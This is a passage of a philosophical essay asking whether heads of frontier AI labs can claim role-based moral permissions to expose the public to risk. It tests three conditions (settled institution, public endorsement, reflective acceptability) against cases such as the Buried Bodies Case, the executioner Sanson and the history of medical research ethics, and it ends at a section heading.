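# Whether Leading a Frontier AI Lab Can Carry Special Moral Permissions

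## What a role permission is and the three conditions it is said to need

Role morality concerns how a person's position in an institution changes what they must or may do. Many think that soldiers may kill other soldiers, judges may send people to prison, and defence lawyers may keep secrets that most people would feel bound to take to the police, but that it would be plainly wrong for a private citizen to do these things. A role permission is a moral permission that someone has only because of their role, to do what would otherwise be wrong.

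Most philosophical argument about role permissions has concerned law, war and government. The question of whether a role carries such permissions now also arises for people who lead frontier AI labs, a much newer role. These labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders are the chief executives and the few directors and senior staff who decide how large a model to train next, which dangerous abilities to test it for, what result would be bad enough to hold it back, who gets access, and how much to tell the public about all this.

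Most of that is ordinary management and needs no special permission. Some of it does:

- Lab leaders may expose the public to catastrophic risk, a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, imposed on people who mostly have no say in it. If a chemist ran a garage experiment with a small chance of poisoning her city, her neighbours would not think it enough that the experiment might also cure a disease.
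- They may withhold information about what a model can do or what went wrong with it. A landlord who knew of a gas leak and kept quiet so as not to frighten buyers would be doing something wrong.
- They may race rivals, cutting short precautions because another company might get there first. A haulier who skips brake checks has a poor excuse in the fact that his competitors skip them too.

Does running an AI lab change the verdict on any of these?

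### What sets a role permission apart

A role permission is most easily confused with a legal right. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) examines professions in which acting for one person means acting against another, among them law, politics and business. One of its central points is that rule-makers may have good reason to allow an act that it would still be wrong for anyone to do. For example, legislators may be wise not to police campaign speeches, but a candidate who lies about her opponent still does wrong. So when no statute forbids a lab to train some model, its leaders are legally free to train it, but that does not settle whether doing so is morally permissible.

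A role obligation is a moral duty that someone has because of their role. A father, for example, has a duty to feed his children that a stranger doesn't have. Feeding children was never wrong, so this duty doesn't permit anything that was prohibited. But the inference from "my job requires it" to "so I may do it" can fail when the act would otherwise be wrong. Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, an essay on wrongdoing by officials, gives the counterexample of a man who signs a contract with the Mafia, which doesn't obligate him to kill gamblers who haven't paid their debts.

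Applbaum makes a similar point with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone cheats, manipulates and dumps poison for personal gain. In Roland, people do the same things, but as faithful trustees for others rather than for personal gain. Rolanders take pride in their virtue, but the people they poison are no better off. A lab leader who cites a duty to shareholders, or to a mission of benefiting humanity, has so far described the kind of duty Rolanders have, and still owes the people at risk an explanation.

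Roles come with rights as well. *Rights, Roles, and Interests* (Mullins, 2019) discusses a parent's right to hear from a doctor about a child's illness, and a police officer's right that others not interfere with police work. Such rights help role-holders carry out their duties by giving other people duties to inform them or not to interfere. A chief executive's claim that her staff not obstruct her is of this kind, and it doesn't settle what the company may do to people outside it.

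Other justifications are open to anyone. A passer-by who smashes a window to get a child out of a burning house doesn't need a special role to justify it. One can identify these justifications by imagining a stranger with the same knowledge and skill in the role-holder's place and checking whether the argument still works. For example, the argument that a model will speed up cancer research, and that this benefit outweighs the danger, works equally well or badly for a chemist in her garage. It may be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the role.

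### The lawyer who kept the secret

In 1973 Robert Garrow attacked a group of friends who were camping in upstate New York and murdered one of them. After his arrest, he insisted that a local attorney, Frank Armani, defend him. Armani had never handled a murder case. He agreed reluctantly and brought in a second lawyer, Francis Belge. The case that followed, known as the Buried Bodies Case, is a staple of legal ethics teaching. Russell (2025) uses it in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* to work out how roles change what is permissible.

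Garrow told his lawyers in confidence that he had also kidnapped, raped and murdered two other teenagers, and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers doubted that he was of sound mind, so they went into the woods and confirmed the story. They told nobody, and the police kept investigating. Parents of the missing teenagers, some of whom knew Armani personally, asked him for information. The lawyers tried to trade what they knew for a lighter sentence, but the prosecution refused. Garrow eventually admitted all the murders under cross-examination, as part of an insanity defence that failed. The lawyers revealed only after his conviction that they had known for months.

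The public response included hate mail and death threats. Belge faced a criminal charge for failing to report a dead body, and a victim's parents brought an ethics complaint against him. Neither succeeded, and the trial judge and the professional committee praised his commitment to his obligations as an attorney.

Russell sets out three accounts of how a role affects its holder's moral situation. On the balancing model, the role gives the lawyer some additional reasons, and she must weigh them with all the others, including the parents' grief, and do what the balance favours. On the shielding model, only the professional code counts. Russell defends a filtering model, on which a role excludes some considerations from the decision and leaves others in. Only shielding and filtering leave room for a role permission in the full sense. On the balancing model, a lawyer might find that her duty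 to the client outweighs the parents' grief, but she could never claim that she didn't have to weigh it. Russell is inclined to think that Armani and Belge had to do what they did, though he thinks the case is hard.

A role permission is said to need three conditions to be more than an excuse: a settled institution, public endorsement and reflective acceptability. No single philosopher states all three together as a test for role permissions. The test combines ideas from several authors who had their own purposes, and a reader can consistently accept one condition and reject another.

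### A settled institution

A settled institution is a lasting arrangement whose rules fix what a role is for, who may hold it, and who can correct or remove the holder. The main source for this condition is Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). Rawls defended utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most good overall, against the charge that it would approve of punishing innocent people whenever that was useful. He did so by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it.

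Suppose a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father replies that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks instead why people put each other in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting people from criminals. A judge gives backward-looking reasons, like the first answer, and a legislator gives forward-looking ones, like the second. A judge may not use the legislator's reasons during a trial. Rawls uses "practice" to mean any activity specified by a system of rules, with its own offices, moves, penalties and defences, such as trials, parliaments and baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike, just this once, because four would be best on the whole, hasn't understood the game. He can campaign for a different rule, but then he is acting as a reformer, which is a different office.

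Role permissions are therefore justified in two steps. Armani can defend not telling the parents by citing the rule that lawyers keep confidences. To defend having lawyers who keep such confidences, he has to explain what would happen to trials without them. Both defenses have to be good, because citing a rule doesn't justify what someone does if their practice deserves no support.

Rawls also shows what goes wrong when the practice is missing. His opponents imagined a case in which "we" would do good by hanging an innocent man. Rawls asks who this "we" is and by what authority it acts. To answer these questions, he describes an institution with this power, which he names telishment. Senior judges, consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, may condemn an innocent person when they think it best for society, provided a wave of similar crimes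 is under way. It is unclear who would check these officials or how anyone could tell whether they had kept within their authority, and nobody would know any longer whether a convict was guilty.

Written out as a standing power in the same way, the permission for the head of an AI company would be roughly that they may expose the public to a chance of mass death whenever they judge the expected benefits large enough. Rawls's questions apply to this rule almost word for word. A defender can reasonably reply by adding checks to the rule, but this concedes that the permission would belong only to a role with those checks.

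The defence lawyer's role meets these conditions well. Legal rules define the purpose of defence counsel and who may practise, and the American Bar Association's 1969 code required lawyers to preserve a client's secrets. Belge had to answer to a court and to a professional committee, either of which could have ruled against him.

Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, uses "institution" broadly, for any set of practices or customs that puts people in publicly recognised positions. Families and the customs between hosts and guests both count, and no written rules are required. On that usage, the head of an AI company already holds an institutional role. Companies also have more structure than most families. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes organisations as large groups with rules, divided labour and lines of command, and notes that even the person at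 the top usually answers to shareholders or others who can remove an errant director.

That is enough to explain why a director owes duties to the company. It does much less for an outsider, someone exposed to a role-holder's acts who neither holds a role in the institution nor agreed to its rules. Shareholders who can sack a chief executive will tend to do so in their own interest. If the role is to permit its holder to endanger outsiders, somebody has to be able to correct the holder on the outsiders' behalf.

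### Public endorsement

Public endorsement means that the public accepts a role and its powers through a process that could have refused them. Tolerance or silence is not enough. Rawls supplies a small part of this condition, since he holds that people must be able to know the rules of a practice. But people can know a rule without ever having had a chance to reject it, so the rest of the condition has to come from Nagel.

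Nagel finds two concerns in all morality, one with what will happen and one with what one is doing. In private life the second sets tight limits, so people may not rob or coerce each other even for good ends. Public institutions serve masses of people and have no private lives of their own, so results weigh more heavily in judging them, and some limits on means loosen. Nagel uses taxation as an example. A man earning $2,000 a year commits robbery if he takes the wallet of a man earning $100,000 at gunpoint. But Nagel thinks the government may legitimately withhold part of the richer man's salary, under threat of prison, and pay it to the poorer man as welfare. No combination of permissible private acts adds up to a tax system, so the permission has to come from the institution.

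On Nagel's account, the institution is fit to give the permission because its legislature must answer periodically to the electorate and a constitution protects individual rights against it. The endorsement he has in mind is a standing power to refuse, together with protection for those who lose the vote, and it doesn't require each person to have said yes. He calls it "a desperate measure" to claim that people consent to being taxed or conscripted by voting or using public services.

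Nagel adds two warnings. First, the powers of an office usually depend on a larger structure around it, and an official who forgets this will overestimate them. A legislature, for example, may concentrate on results partly because courts can stop it. Second, an institution's defects can sometimes absorb part of an official's guilt, but that excuse becomes less plausible as the official gains power and independence. Both warnings seem unfavorable to anyone who holds a powerful office with little structure around it. It is also unclear how far, if at all, Nagel's argument applies to companies. He writes mainly about the state and extends what he says "in some degree" to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements, but he doesn't mention businesses in that list.

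Another of Russell's cases illustrates the condition with a risk of the relevant kind. In November 2007 the nuclear reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, closed for routine maintenance, and inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The commission kept it shut. But Chalk River was one of the few reactors in the world that made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. Linda Keen, the commission's president, put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. Ministers pressed her to reopen the reactor. She refused, arguing that her mandate, the purpose and powers given to her role, covered nuclear safety and not the supply of isotopes. Parliament then overruled her with emergency legislation, which passed the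 House of Commons unanimously.

Keen thought this entirely proper. She objected to the private pressure. The vote did not change the reactor, the shortage or the estimate of danger, but it meant that elected representatives had accepted the danger for the people who would bear it. Russell agrees with her, even assuming that Parliament weighed things correctly and reopening was for the best. A lab leader who weighs the promise of a new model against a small chance of disaster is doing Parliament's part without having been elected to do it.

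The lawyers have a decent claim to public endorsement, though a less tidy one than their claim to a settled institution. An association of lawyers wrote the code they followed. If they had had nothing else to rely on, their mandate would have been self-set, meaning that the holders of a role write and revise it themselves, and the outraged letter-writers would have had a strong point. But the US Constitution protects the right to a defence, and a judge with the power to let the charge against Belge go ahead considered it and praised him instead. The outrage doesn't count as refusal, because endorsement attaches to the role and its powers, and people can endorse a role while hating something it permits. For the same reason, popularity wouldn't have counted as endorsement either. An opinion poll can record a view, but unlike a statute, it can't refuse a permission.

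### Reflective acceptability

Reflective acceptability is the condition that people would accept the role after informed reflection. If the role permits harm, this includes the people who may be harmed. The phrase goes back to Michael Hardimon's article *Role Obligations* (1994), in which he wanted to explain why sisters, citizens and bus drivers have the duties they have. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, whose content depends on the role's function, and "whose normative force flows from the role". He doesn't extend reflective acceptability to permissions.

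Hardimon was concerned with roles that people never chose, such as being a sister. If the duties of such roles bind people anyway, there has to be a way to exclude bad roles. His test is reflective acceptability, which a role passes if the person who holds it would judge, on reflection, that people ought to fill it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' work, Hardimon also denies that role obligations are "comprehensive and transparent". They don't cover everything a person ought to do, and people can't always tell what their role obligations are. That uncertainty should worry anyone in a new role. A doctor who is unsure what her role requires can consult a long professional tradition, while the head of an AI lab has only a few years of argument to consult, much of it among heads of AI labs.

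Armani meets the condition as Hardimon uses it, since he reflected on his role about as much as one could ask. He felt torn between his client's right to "a proper defense" and the grief of the dead girl's parents, and by his own account he was uneasy throughout the case. He still concluded that a justice system in which clients cannot speak freely to their lawyers is no justice system.

### Whether an institution can create moral force at all

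Hardimon opposed what he called the standard view, on which people have only the role duties they agreed to take on. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replied that the standard view is true when better stated. His objection does not depend on the details of Hardimon's theory. An institution's rules are facts about what some group expects and enforces, and criminal gangs also have ranks, duties and discipline. A rule therefore binds someone morally only if something outside the institution gives it that force. For example, the person may have consented, or may have shared in the benefits of a cooperative scheme and so in fairness owe a share of the work.

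Applbaum starts from a similar view. He holds that the rules of a role are whatever they happen to be and may not match what is morally required. His main example is the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the Revolution with equal professionalism.

Moreau denies that choice makes role obligations binding. In many Indigenous communities in North America, she points out, women are born into the role of water-keeper and must collect and purify the community's water, and grown children in many cultures owe their parents far more than they ever agreed to. A theory that recognised only chosen duties would exclude many that people rightly take seriously. She proposes that different role obligations bind in different ways, and she allows that even unjust institutions sometimes generate real ones. This seems a good reply to the claim that consent is always necessary, but a weaker one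 to the claim that something outside the institution is always necessary. Moreau herself requires that a genuine obligation be consistent with respect for the equal value of everyone's life, and no institution can supply that standard for itself.

Someone on Hardimon's side could say that reflective acceptability already supplies the outside justification, since a role has moral force of its own only if it is worth having. Simmons can answer that the force then comes from the role's worth rather than from the role itself. I don't think it matters much who is right about family roles like sister and son.

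## The executioner of Paris and the limits of an established office

A lawful public office is a harder case than a gang for anyone who doubts that institutions can create moral permissions, because nobody respected the gang's rules to begin with. *Professional Detachment* (Applbaum, 1995) uses one of the grimmest such offices, the executioner of Paris, and its most famous holder, Charles-Henri Sanson. Applbaum later opened *Ethics for Adversaries* with Sanson as well.

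### Sanson's career

Sanson's great-grandfather had been executioner of Paris, and the post had stayed in the family. A convent school in Rouen made Sanson leave when it learned what his father did. He began to study medicine, but when his father had a stroke, Sanson took over the work in his mid-teens to support the family. He took the oath of office in 1778, under Louis XVI.

When the Revolution began, the journalist Camille Desmoulins denounced Sanson as a royalist, but Sanson kept his post. He advised the new Assembly that the old methods were unsuited to several executions in a row, because the equipment broke and a tired executioner had accidents. In April 1792 he tested the guillotine on straw bales and live sheep. He used it on a robber eight days later and on the king in January 1793.

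After that he beheaded the revolutionaries, one faction at a time. In October 1793 he and ten assistants killed 21 Girondins, politicians who had lost a power struggle in the National Convention, in 36 minutes. In 1794 he executed Hébert, Danton and Desmoulins, and then Robespierre, who had helped send them to their deaths. The usual count for his career is 2,918 executions. He resigned in 1795, in poor health, and his son succeeded him. In nineteenth-century memoirs of the family, he leaves the scaffold ill one day in June 1794, before his assistants have finished executing 54 prisoners. Some of that literature is invented, and it is weak evidence of what he felt.

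Applbaum thinks Sanson saw exactly what he was doing, unlike Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who helped organise the Holocaust and whose official jargon, according to Hannah Arendt, kept him from thinking about what he did. Sanson had professional standards of his own, and he was notorious enough that people kept demanding an explanation from him. That makes him a useful comparison for the heads of AI companies, several of whom speak openly about how dangerous their products could become.

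### Four arguments for the executioner

Applbaum gives Sanson the best defence he can and has him debate Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a journalist of the period. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26: Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”*, a set of notes for a philosophy of law course, summarizes the exchange. Mercier first accuses Sanson of killing for pay. Sanson answers that lawyers, doctors and soldiers also take money for their work, and that he at least doesn't charge by the job. He adds that he meets high technical and ethical standards, which other executioners are best able to judge. Mercier asks for a reason that would persuade someone who isn't an executioner.

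Sanson defends his work as obedience to lawful authority. He argues that the law requires the criminal's death, that whatever the law requires is good, and that obeying a good law can't make a man bad. Mercier denies that whatever the law requires is good. He adds that even a law that requires executions doesn't require anyone in particular to become an executioner. Sanson replies that he acts in Mercier's name and for his benefit, so if he is to blame, Mercier is too. This doesn't clear Sanson. Mercier accepts that they would share the blame and concludes that capital punishment is wrong because it turns men into killers. Sanson's record weakens his argument further, because the authority he obeyed changed with whoever controlled the courts. He obeyed the Convention when it condemned the king, then the tribunal that condemned leading members of the Convention, then the men who overthrew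 Robespierre.

So Sanson needs a purpose for his obedience, and he finds it in public necessity. He says that executions by the state stop citizens from taking revenge themselves. Many people were ready to kill Robespierre, but only Sanson could do it as an execution. He even claims to be justified in executing an innocent person whom an authorised court has condemned, because people who trust the courts to punish won't form mobs. He isn't a mere instrument, since he would resign if the state became so unstable that carrying out its orders no longer served public order.

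This is a serious argument, and it may well cover the execution of a murderer in a quiet year, but it depends on executions producing trust. By one count the Revolutionary Tribunal passed 2,791 death sentences between March 1793 and May 1795, and it's hard to believe that these made Parisians trust the courts. The promise to resign had little effect either. Sanson stayed in office through the fall of the monarchy, the Convention's purge of its own members and the fall of Robespierre, until his health gave out. Montaigne, from whom Applbaum takes the phrase "necessary offices", thought the public good required some people to lie, betray and massacre, but that those who did so sacrificed their honour and their conscience for their country.

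Mercier then asks why Sanson doesn't refuse at least the worst assignments, and Sanson appeals to professional neutrality. If he picks which prisoners to kill, he says, he personally condemns each one he kills and becomes an assassin rather than an executioner. In his view, he must judge whether a life in the role is worthy, but once he has committed himself to it, he can't reject the particular acts it requires, any more than Rawls's batter can ask for a fourth strike.

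This is ingenious, but Mercier asked Sanson to refuse sometimes, not to choose his victims. A refusal needn't rest on a private opinion about who deserves to die. Sanson could have refused whenever the court hadn't held a real trial. A soldier who refuses an unlawful order doesn't become the personal author of every lawful order he obeys. Applbaum reaches a similar view about British civil servants, whom he compares to the self-effacing butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. He argues that public servants must judge whether a policy is just and whether it is legitimate, and that this judgment will sometimes justify disobeying.

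Sanson's remaining argument is the division of moral labour. The tribunal decides who is guilty and he carries out the sentence, and if he lets his own views interfere, he replaces the rule of law with arbitrariness. Lawyers, politicians and business executives similarly argue that each of them may attend to only a few considerations because the system as a whole attends to all of them. Applbaum thinks any such argument has to meet a factual and a conceptual requirement. Its defenders have to describe the mechanism that turns everyone's partial efforts into a good result, and show that it is working. They also have to explain why each participant has a good reason to do their part, because a good overall arrangement doesn't automatically provide one. Public debate may benefit when people hold conflicting beliefs, for example, but this gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one.

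Sanson's justification for deferring to the court fails on the facts of the Terror. Antoine Fouquier-Tinville, the Revolutionary Tribunal's prosecutor, routinely told him each morning whether to put up the guillotine that day, before the judges had given judgment. Sanson left questions of guilt to the court, but the court often didn't weigh them, so nobody did. He was unusually well placed to notice this. Skladany (2009), in *The Executive as Executioner and the Informed Governance Principle*, challenges this division of labor from the leader's side. He proposes that a head of government who doesn't oppose the death penalty should personally carry out at least one execution, because leaders have a duty to be informed about the most important policies they answer for.

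### A good executioner and a good man

Sanson assumes that a profession's standards carry moral weight, so a man who meets them can't be doing wrong. Applbaum denies this with a thesis he calls practice positivism. He models it on legal positivism, which holds that what the law is and what it ought to be are separate questions.

On this account, a role consists of the rules of some practice, and one learns them from what practitioners teach, expect and punish, much as one learns from a rule book how a bishop moves in chess. Learning the rules this way doesn't show whether they are good. So the fact that a role's rules permit killing doesn't establish that killing is morally permissible. It also follows that there can be roles that a person performs well only by being bad, and Applbaum thinks Sanson's was one.

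Practice positivism also works against the virtuous. A role can require too little, because a practitioner may never have acquired a duty to follow even a good set of rules. Applbaum's example is doctors in American health maintenance organisations, which are insurers that also manage medical care. These doctors may not have taken on every duty of the traditional doctor-patient relationship. A role can also permit too much, when someone promises to follow bad rules and thinks the promise settles whether to follow them.

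Many writers on medicine disagree, because they think some practices have a morality built in. The bioethicist John D. Arras sorted their theories into types, one of which derives the morality of medicine from its proper purpose. On such a view, a doctor who poisons a patient on government orders isn't practising medicine. The title of Applbaum's chapter, "Doctor, Schmoctor", suggests the retort. If the poisoner isn't a doctor, we can call him a schmoctor and ask why he shouldn't be one. The answer will have to mention the patient, not just the definition of a doctor. This approach works even less well for Sanson's trade, because an executioner's proper purpose implies little more than that he should kill quickly and only on a court's orders.

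On another view in Arras's list, the profession alone sets its norms, "by physicians, for physicians". Practice positivism allows that a profession can set its own mandate, but denies that the mandate is good just because the profession set it. Arras also describes a more plausible view, on which professional norms evolve in tension with outside moral standards. This view supports most of Applbaum's position, because the outside standards correct the profession's norms.

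### Why "execution" doesn't replace "killing"

A defender can grant all this and still deny that Sanson needs a special permission. Executing a prisoner requires courts and sentences, just as hitting a single requires the rules of baseball. Rawls made a similar point about practices, and John Searle developed it into a general account of how rules create new kinds of action. The defender concludes that if an execution exists only as a move within a legal practice, we can judge it only by the rules of that practice. It would then be a mistake to ask how a role can permit what would *otherwise* be wrong, because the act would not exist without the role.

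Applbaum calls this the argument from redescription. He accepts that practices create new descriptions of an act but denies that the old ones stop being true. When Sanson released the blade over Louis XVI, he carried out a sentence, dropped a weight, killed a man and made Marie Antoinette a widow. Legal practice made the first description possible, but the others remained true. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, a history of the debate over lawyers' morals, give an everyday example. A ballplayer on a vacant lot who hits a ball through somebody's window may have scored a home run, but he has still broken the window.

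Sanson's act was an execution, but he also killed a man, so he still has to answer the moral objection to killing. Applbaum's argument shows that calling the act an execution doesn't answer it. Sanson may still have a good answer, since killing can be justified in self-defence, and the argument doesn't show that every execution is murder.

*Are Lawyers Liars?* (Applbaum 1998) replies to critics of the Sanson article, which had ended by suggesting that lawyers are serial liars because they try to make people believe things they themselves think false. Lawyers protested that Applbaum had misdescribed zealous advocacy. He replied that the legal profession was the one misdescribing it. The profession's model rules prohibit dishonesty but define it narrowly. Under a comment on one rule, for example, statements about what a party would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as statements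 of material fact. Applbaum asks why, in that case, anyone bothers to make them. He concludes that lawyers may not be "Liars®", as the profession defines the term, and still be liars. He also mentions the strappado, a torture in which the victim hung by the arms. It was still torture even though Florence had rules for it. Machiavelli, who went through it six times, implied that a victim could complain if his torturers hoisted him too high.

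Luban and Wendel add a case with real victims, the lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. In pre-trial questioning, the company's lawyers asked the women who sued how often they'd had anal sex, and for the names and addresses of their sexual partners. Officially the lawyers were looking for other causes of infection, and the judge allowed the questions. One woman compared them to "an obscene telephone call", and many dropped their cases, which was what the company wanted. Both "obtaining evidence for the defence" and "humiliating injured women until they gave up" were true descriptions of what the lawyers did.

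The best counterexample is surgery. A surgeon and a street fighter both cut people with knives, but only the street fighter maims, and the surgeon's role seems to explain the difference. We can also explain it without mentioning the role, because the patient agreed to the cut and the surgeon makes it to heal. Surgery is still cutting, and a fact about the patient keeps it from being maiming. Cover (1986), in *Violence and the Word*, made a similar point against legal scholars who treated law mainly as a language in which people claim and declare meanings. He agreed that law does this, but insisted that it does so within an "organized social practice of violence".

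The AI industry has words of this kind too. "Deployment" accurately describes what a company does when it releases a model. But if the model has dangerous abilities, the company has also exposed people to danger, and it owes those people a justification for exposing them.

### What an institution can permit

Applbaum concludes that institutions and roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong, but he allows exceptions. The most promising rests on fair play, the duty Simmons mentioned to do one's share in a scheme one benefits from. Applbaum turns this duty into a permission by arguing that someone who willingly profits from a rough game may have no complaint when he is treated roughly himself. On this argument, Robespierre had about the weakest complaint of anyone Sanson killed, and a far weaker one than the relatives who died beside Cécile Renault,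 a young woman accused of plotting against Robespierre's life. Applbaum thinks the exceptions cover little of the harm that professionals inflict. The exceptions look least promising for outsiders, such as someone who has never used a chatbot and so hasn't joined any scheme.

His position also depends on a view of morality in which a harm needs a justification that each person who bears it could reasonably accept. He says that if straightforward consequentialism is true, so that only the sum of good and bad results matters, there is no deep objection to a profession whose good and bad results balance. A lab leader who defends a dangerous release by its expected benefits takes the consequentialist side of that disagreement, and Sanson's case won't settle it.

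Defenders of the professions have several replies that don't require consequentialism. Charles Fried argued that a lawyer is a kind of friend to her client, and that when the legal system produces a bad outcome "the wrong is wholly institutional". Critics answered that someone who adopts a friend's aims as her own becomes responsible for them. Others have argued that lawyers protect their clients' autonomy. Luban and Wendel reply that the Dalkon Shield lawyers protected their client's autonomy *by* humiliating innocent people, so they can't take credit for the protection while disowning the humiliation. It is also unclear why the client in that case, a corporation, has the kind of autonomy that deserves such protection.

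The strongest reply comes from legal ethicists of the past two decades or so, including Wendel and the New Zealand philosopher Tim Dare. They argue that people in a free society disagree deeply and in good faith about what is right, so they need laws and procedures to settle disputes. A lawyer who reopens the moral question with each client imposes her own view on everyone else. These laws and procedures therefore give her an "exclusionary reason", the philosopher Joseph Raz's term for a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

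This is a modern version of Sanson's argument about arbitrariness, and a better one because it specifies what kind of institution can support it. The settlement deserves respect because a pluralist democracy reached it by procedures that treat citizens fairly. The Revolutionary Tribunal of 1794 does not meet that condition. Wendel also holds that lawyers owe fidelity to the law, which can mean refusing a client. He and Luban condemn the US government lawyers who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote secret opinions approving torture by the CIA in the mistaken belief that their job was to give the president what he wanted. An executioner with the same fidelity to law would have wanted to see a verdict before putting up the guillotine. Markovits (2003) adds in *Legal Ethics from the Lawyer's Point of View* that some of a lawyer's most pressing moral problems would remain even if the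 standard defence of adversarial trials were correct.

### Sanson and the three conditions

Sanson's office meets the first condition, a settled institution, very well. It was lasting and had a clear purpose, custom fixed who would hold it, and his superiors could instruct him. It passed from a monarchy to a republic without a change of staff. But the courts whose sentences justified the office lost their independence, and nobody with power over Sanson used it on behalf of the condemned. This is a severe case of what Nagel warned about, a role whose powers made sense only within a larger structure that had stopped working.

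The evidence that the public endorsed Sanson's work is mixed and varies by period. Under the king the public had no formal way to refuse, but shortly before the Revolution a crowd freed Jean Louschart before Sanson could execute him. According to *The Bloody Family History of Guillotine* (2018), France never used the wheel as a punishment again. The office's best claim to endorsement came in 1791 and 1792, when elected assemblies adopted a new penal code and approved the guillotine. Even the king's execution followed a Convention vote, carried by a majority of one. But endorsement requires a body that can still refuse. By the end of 1793, members of the Convention who had lost the argument were being executed, so the votes of those who remained are poor evidence that anyone accepted what Sanson was doing.

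Applbaum's Sanson easily passes Hardimon's version of the reflective acceptability test, since he has thought harder about his work than most people do about theirs. His role is harder to justify to the people he might kill. A Parisian who didn't know whether she would be a victim of crime, a suspect or a bystander might well accept an executioner who kills only after a fair trial, since the alternative might be a mob. It's much harder to see why she would accept one who kills anyone the current rulers send him.

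An office can be fully established without making its holder's acts permissible. Even if an AI lab had a strong board, a code of conduct and a professional association for a century, its leaders would still have to show why they may endanger outsiders.

Sanson's settled office is still his best argument, because only a court, a sentence and a public post separate the man who executed Robespierre from the many who would gladly have killed him. Whatever permission Sanson had to execute a convicted murderer in 1780 came from those three things. A settled institution therefore looks necessary for this kind of permission, though not sufficient. One case can't prove that every role permission requires one.

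Lab leaders differ from Sanson in two ways, one of which makes their conduct easier to defend and the other harder. Sanson meant his prisoners to die, whereas a lab leader who releases a dangerous model hopes that nobody will, and people accept many risks of death that they would never accept as deliberate killings. But Sanson could say, truthfully in an ordinary year, that a tribunal had weighed the case for each execution. A chief executive who both decides how much danger is acceptable and releases the model has no such tribunal, so she can't defend a narrow view of her job by saying that somebody else is responsible for the rest.

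## How medical researchers gained permission to expose people to risk

If permission to endanger outsiders requires a settled institution, a lab leader can object that every settled role was once new. The first defence lawyers had no code or professional committee behind them. Institutions usually develop around people who are already doing the work, so if nobody may rely on a role until its institution is complete, it's hard to see how any role came to carry permissions.

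The objection is right that newness alone can't rule out a permission. None of the three conditions requires a role to be old, and a legislature could create an office within a year that had a clear purpose, a public vote behind it and someone able to dismiss its holder. But even if a new role can acquire permissions, the people who hold it may not have them yet. Medical research is a good case for studying that early period, because the researcher's role is fairly recent and involves exposing some people to risk for the benefit of others.

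### Experiments before there were rules

In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, put matter from a cowpox sore into the arm of James Phipps, his gardener's eight-year-old son. Some weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox to see if he would fall ill. He didn't, which gave Jenner evidence for vaccination. No committee had approved the test, but Jenner has a decent defence that doesn't depend on his role. Careful parents already paid English doctors to do the more dangerous half of the test, infecting healthy children with smallpox, because the mild illness that usually followed protected them from a worse one.

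Walter Reed, a US Army doctor, had a different defence when he studied yellow fever in Cuba in 1900. His volunteers signed contracts, in English and Spanish, warning them that the disease could endanger their lives. They got $100 in gold, and another $100 if they fell ill. That much money may have put unfair pressure on poor immigrants. But if their consent was valid, it would have equally justified anyone else with Reed's knowledge in running the experiments.

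So early researchers were permitted to run the experiments they could justify by the standards that apply to everyone. This also answers the worry about who goes first, because members of a new profession can begin with acts that need no special permission and build their institution while doing them. They act wrongly when they go beyond such acts with only their role as justification.

### Consent at Nuremberg

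Between December 1946 and August 1947, an American military tribunal in Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for crimes that included experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Experimenters had frozen prisoners, infected them with typhus and put them in low-pressure chambers, killing some of them. The defence pointed out that American doctors had infected convicts in Illinois with malaria, and that no international law set out what experimenters were allowed to do. Germany's own interior ministry had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent, but they protected nobody in the camps.

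The judges convicted 16 of the defendants, and their verdict included ten principles that became *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). They began with, and did not reject, the usual argument for human experiments, that these "yield results for the good of society that are unprocurable by other methods". The Code requires an experiment to aim at such results, and limits its risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. But it makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and consent counts only if the subject is free from force and fraud and understands what the experiment involves. Researchers could no longer cite the good of society instead of asking for consent. This is close to Russell's filtering model, because without consent the benefit doesn't count as a reason to go ahead.

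The Code also required researchers to let subjects quit, and to stop an experiment that looked likely to injure or kill. But it made each experimenter personally responsible for checking the quality of consent and assigned no one to oversee the experimenters. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, later said that American doctors had thought it a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for ordinary physicians.

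In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted its own principles, the Declaration of Helsinki. The first version let a legal guardian consent to research on behalf of someone who couldn't. Without such a rule, nobody could test a treatment on children with leukaemia. A 1975 revision added review by an independent committee.

The Declaration was a mandate the medical profession set for itself, and to a large extent it still is. The World Medical Association's own assembly adopted the current text, the eighth revision of the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). The process has become more open. The Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* describes a working group from 19 countries and two public comment periods in which 110 partners gave their views on the draft. Ethics committees must now have at least one member of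 the general public, according to *WMA Adopts 2024 Revision of the Declaration of Helsinki*, a summary by the consultancy Clinical Pathways. But people who comment on a draft can't refuse it, so none of this amounts to public endorsement. The Declaration's requirements bind researchers most firmly where governments have written them into law.

### Why the profession's own judgment wasn't enough

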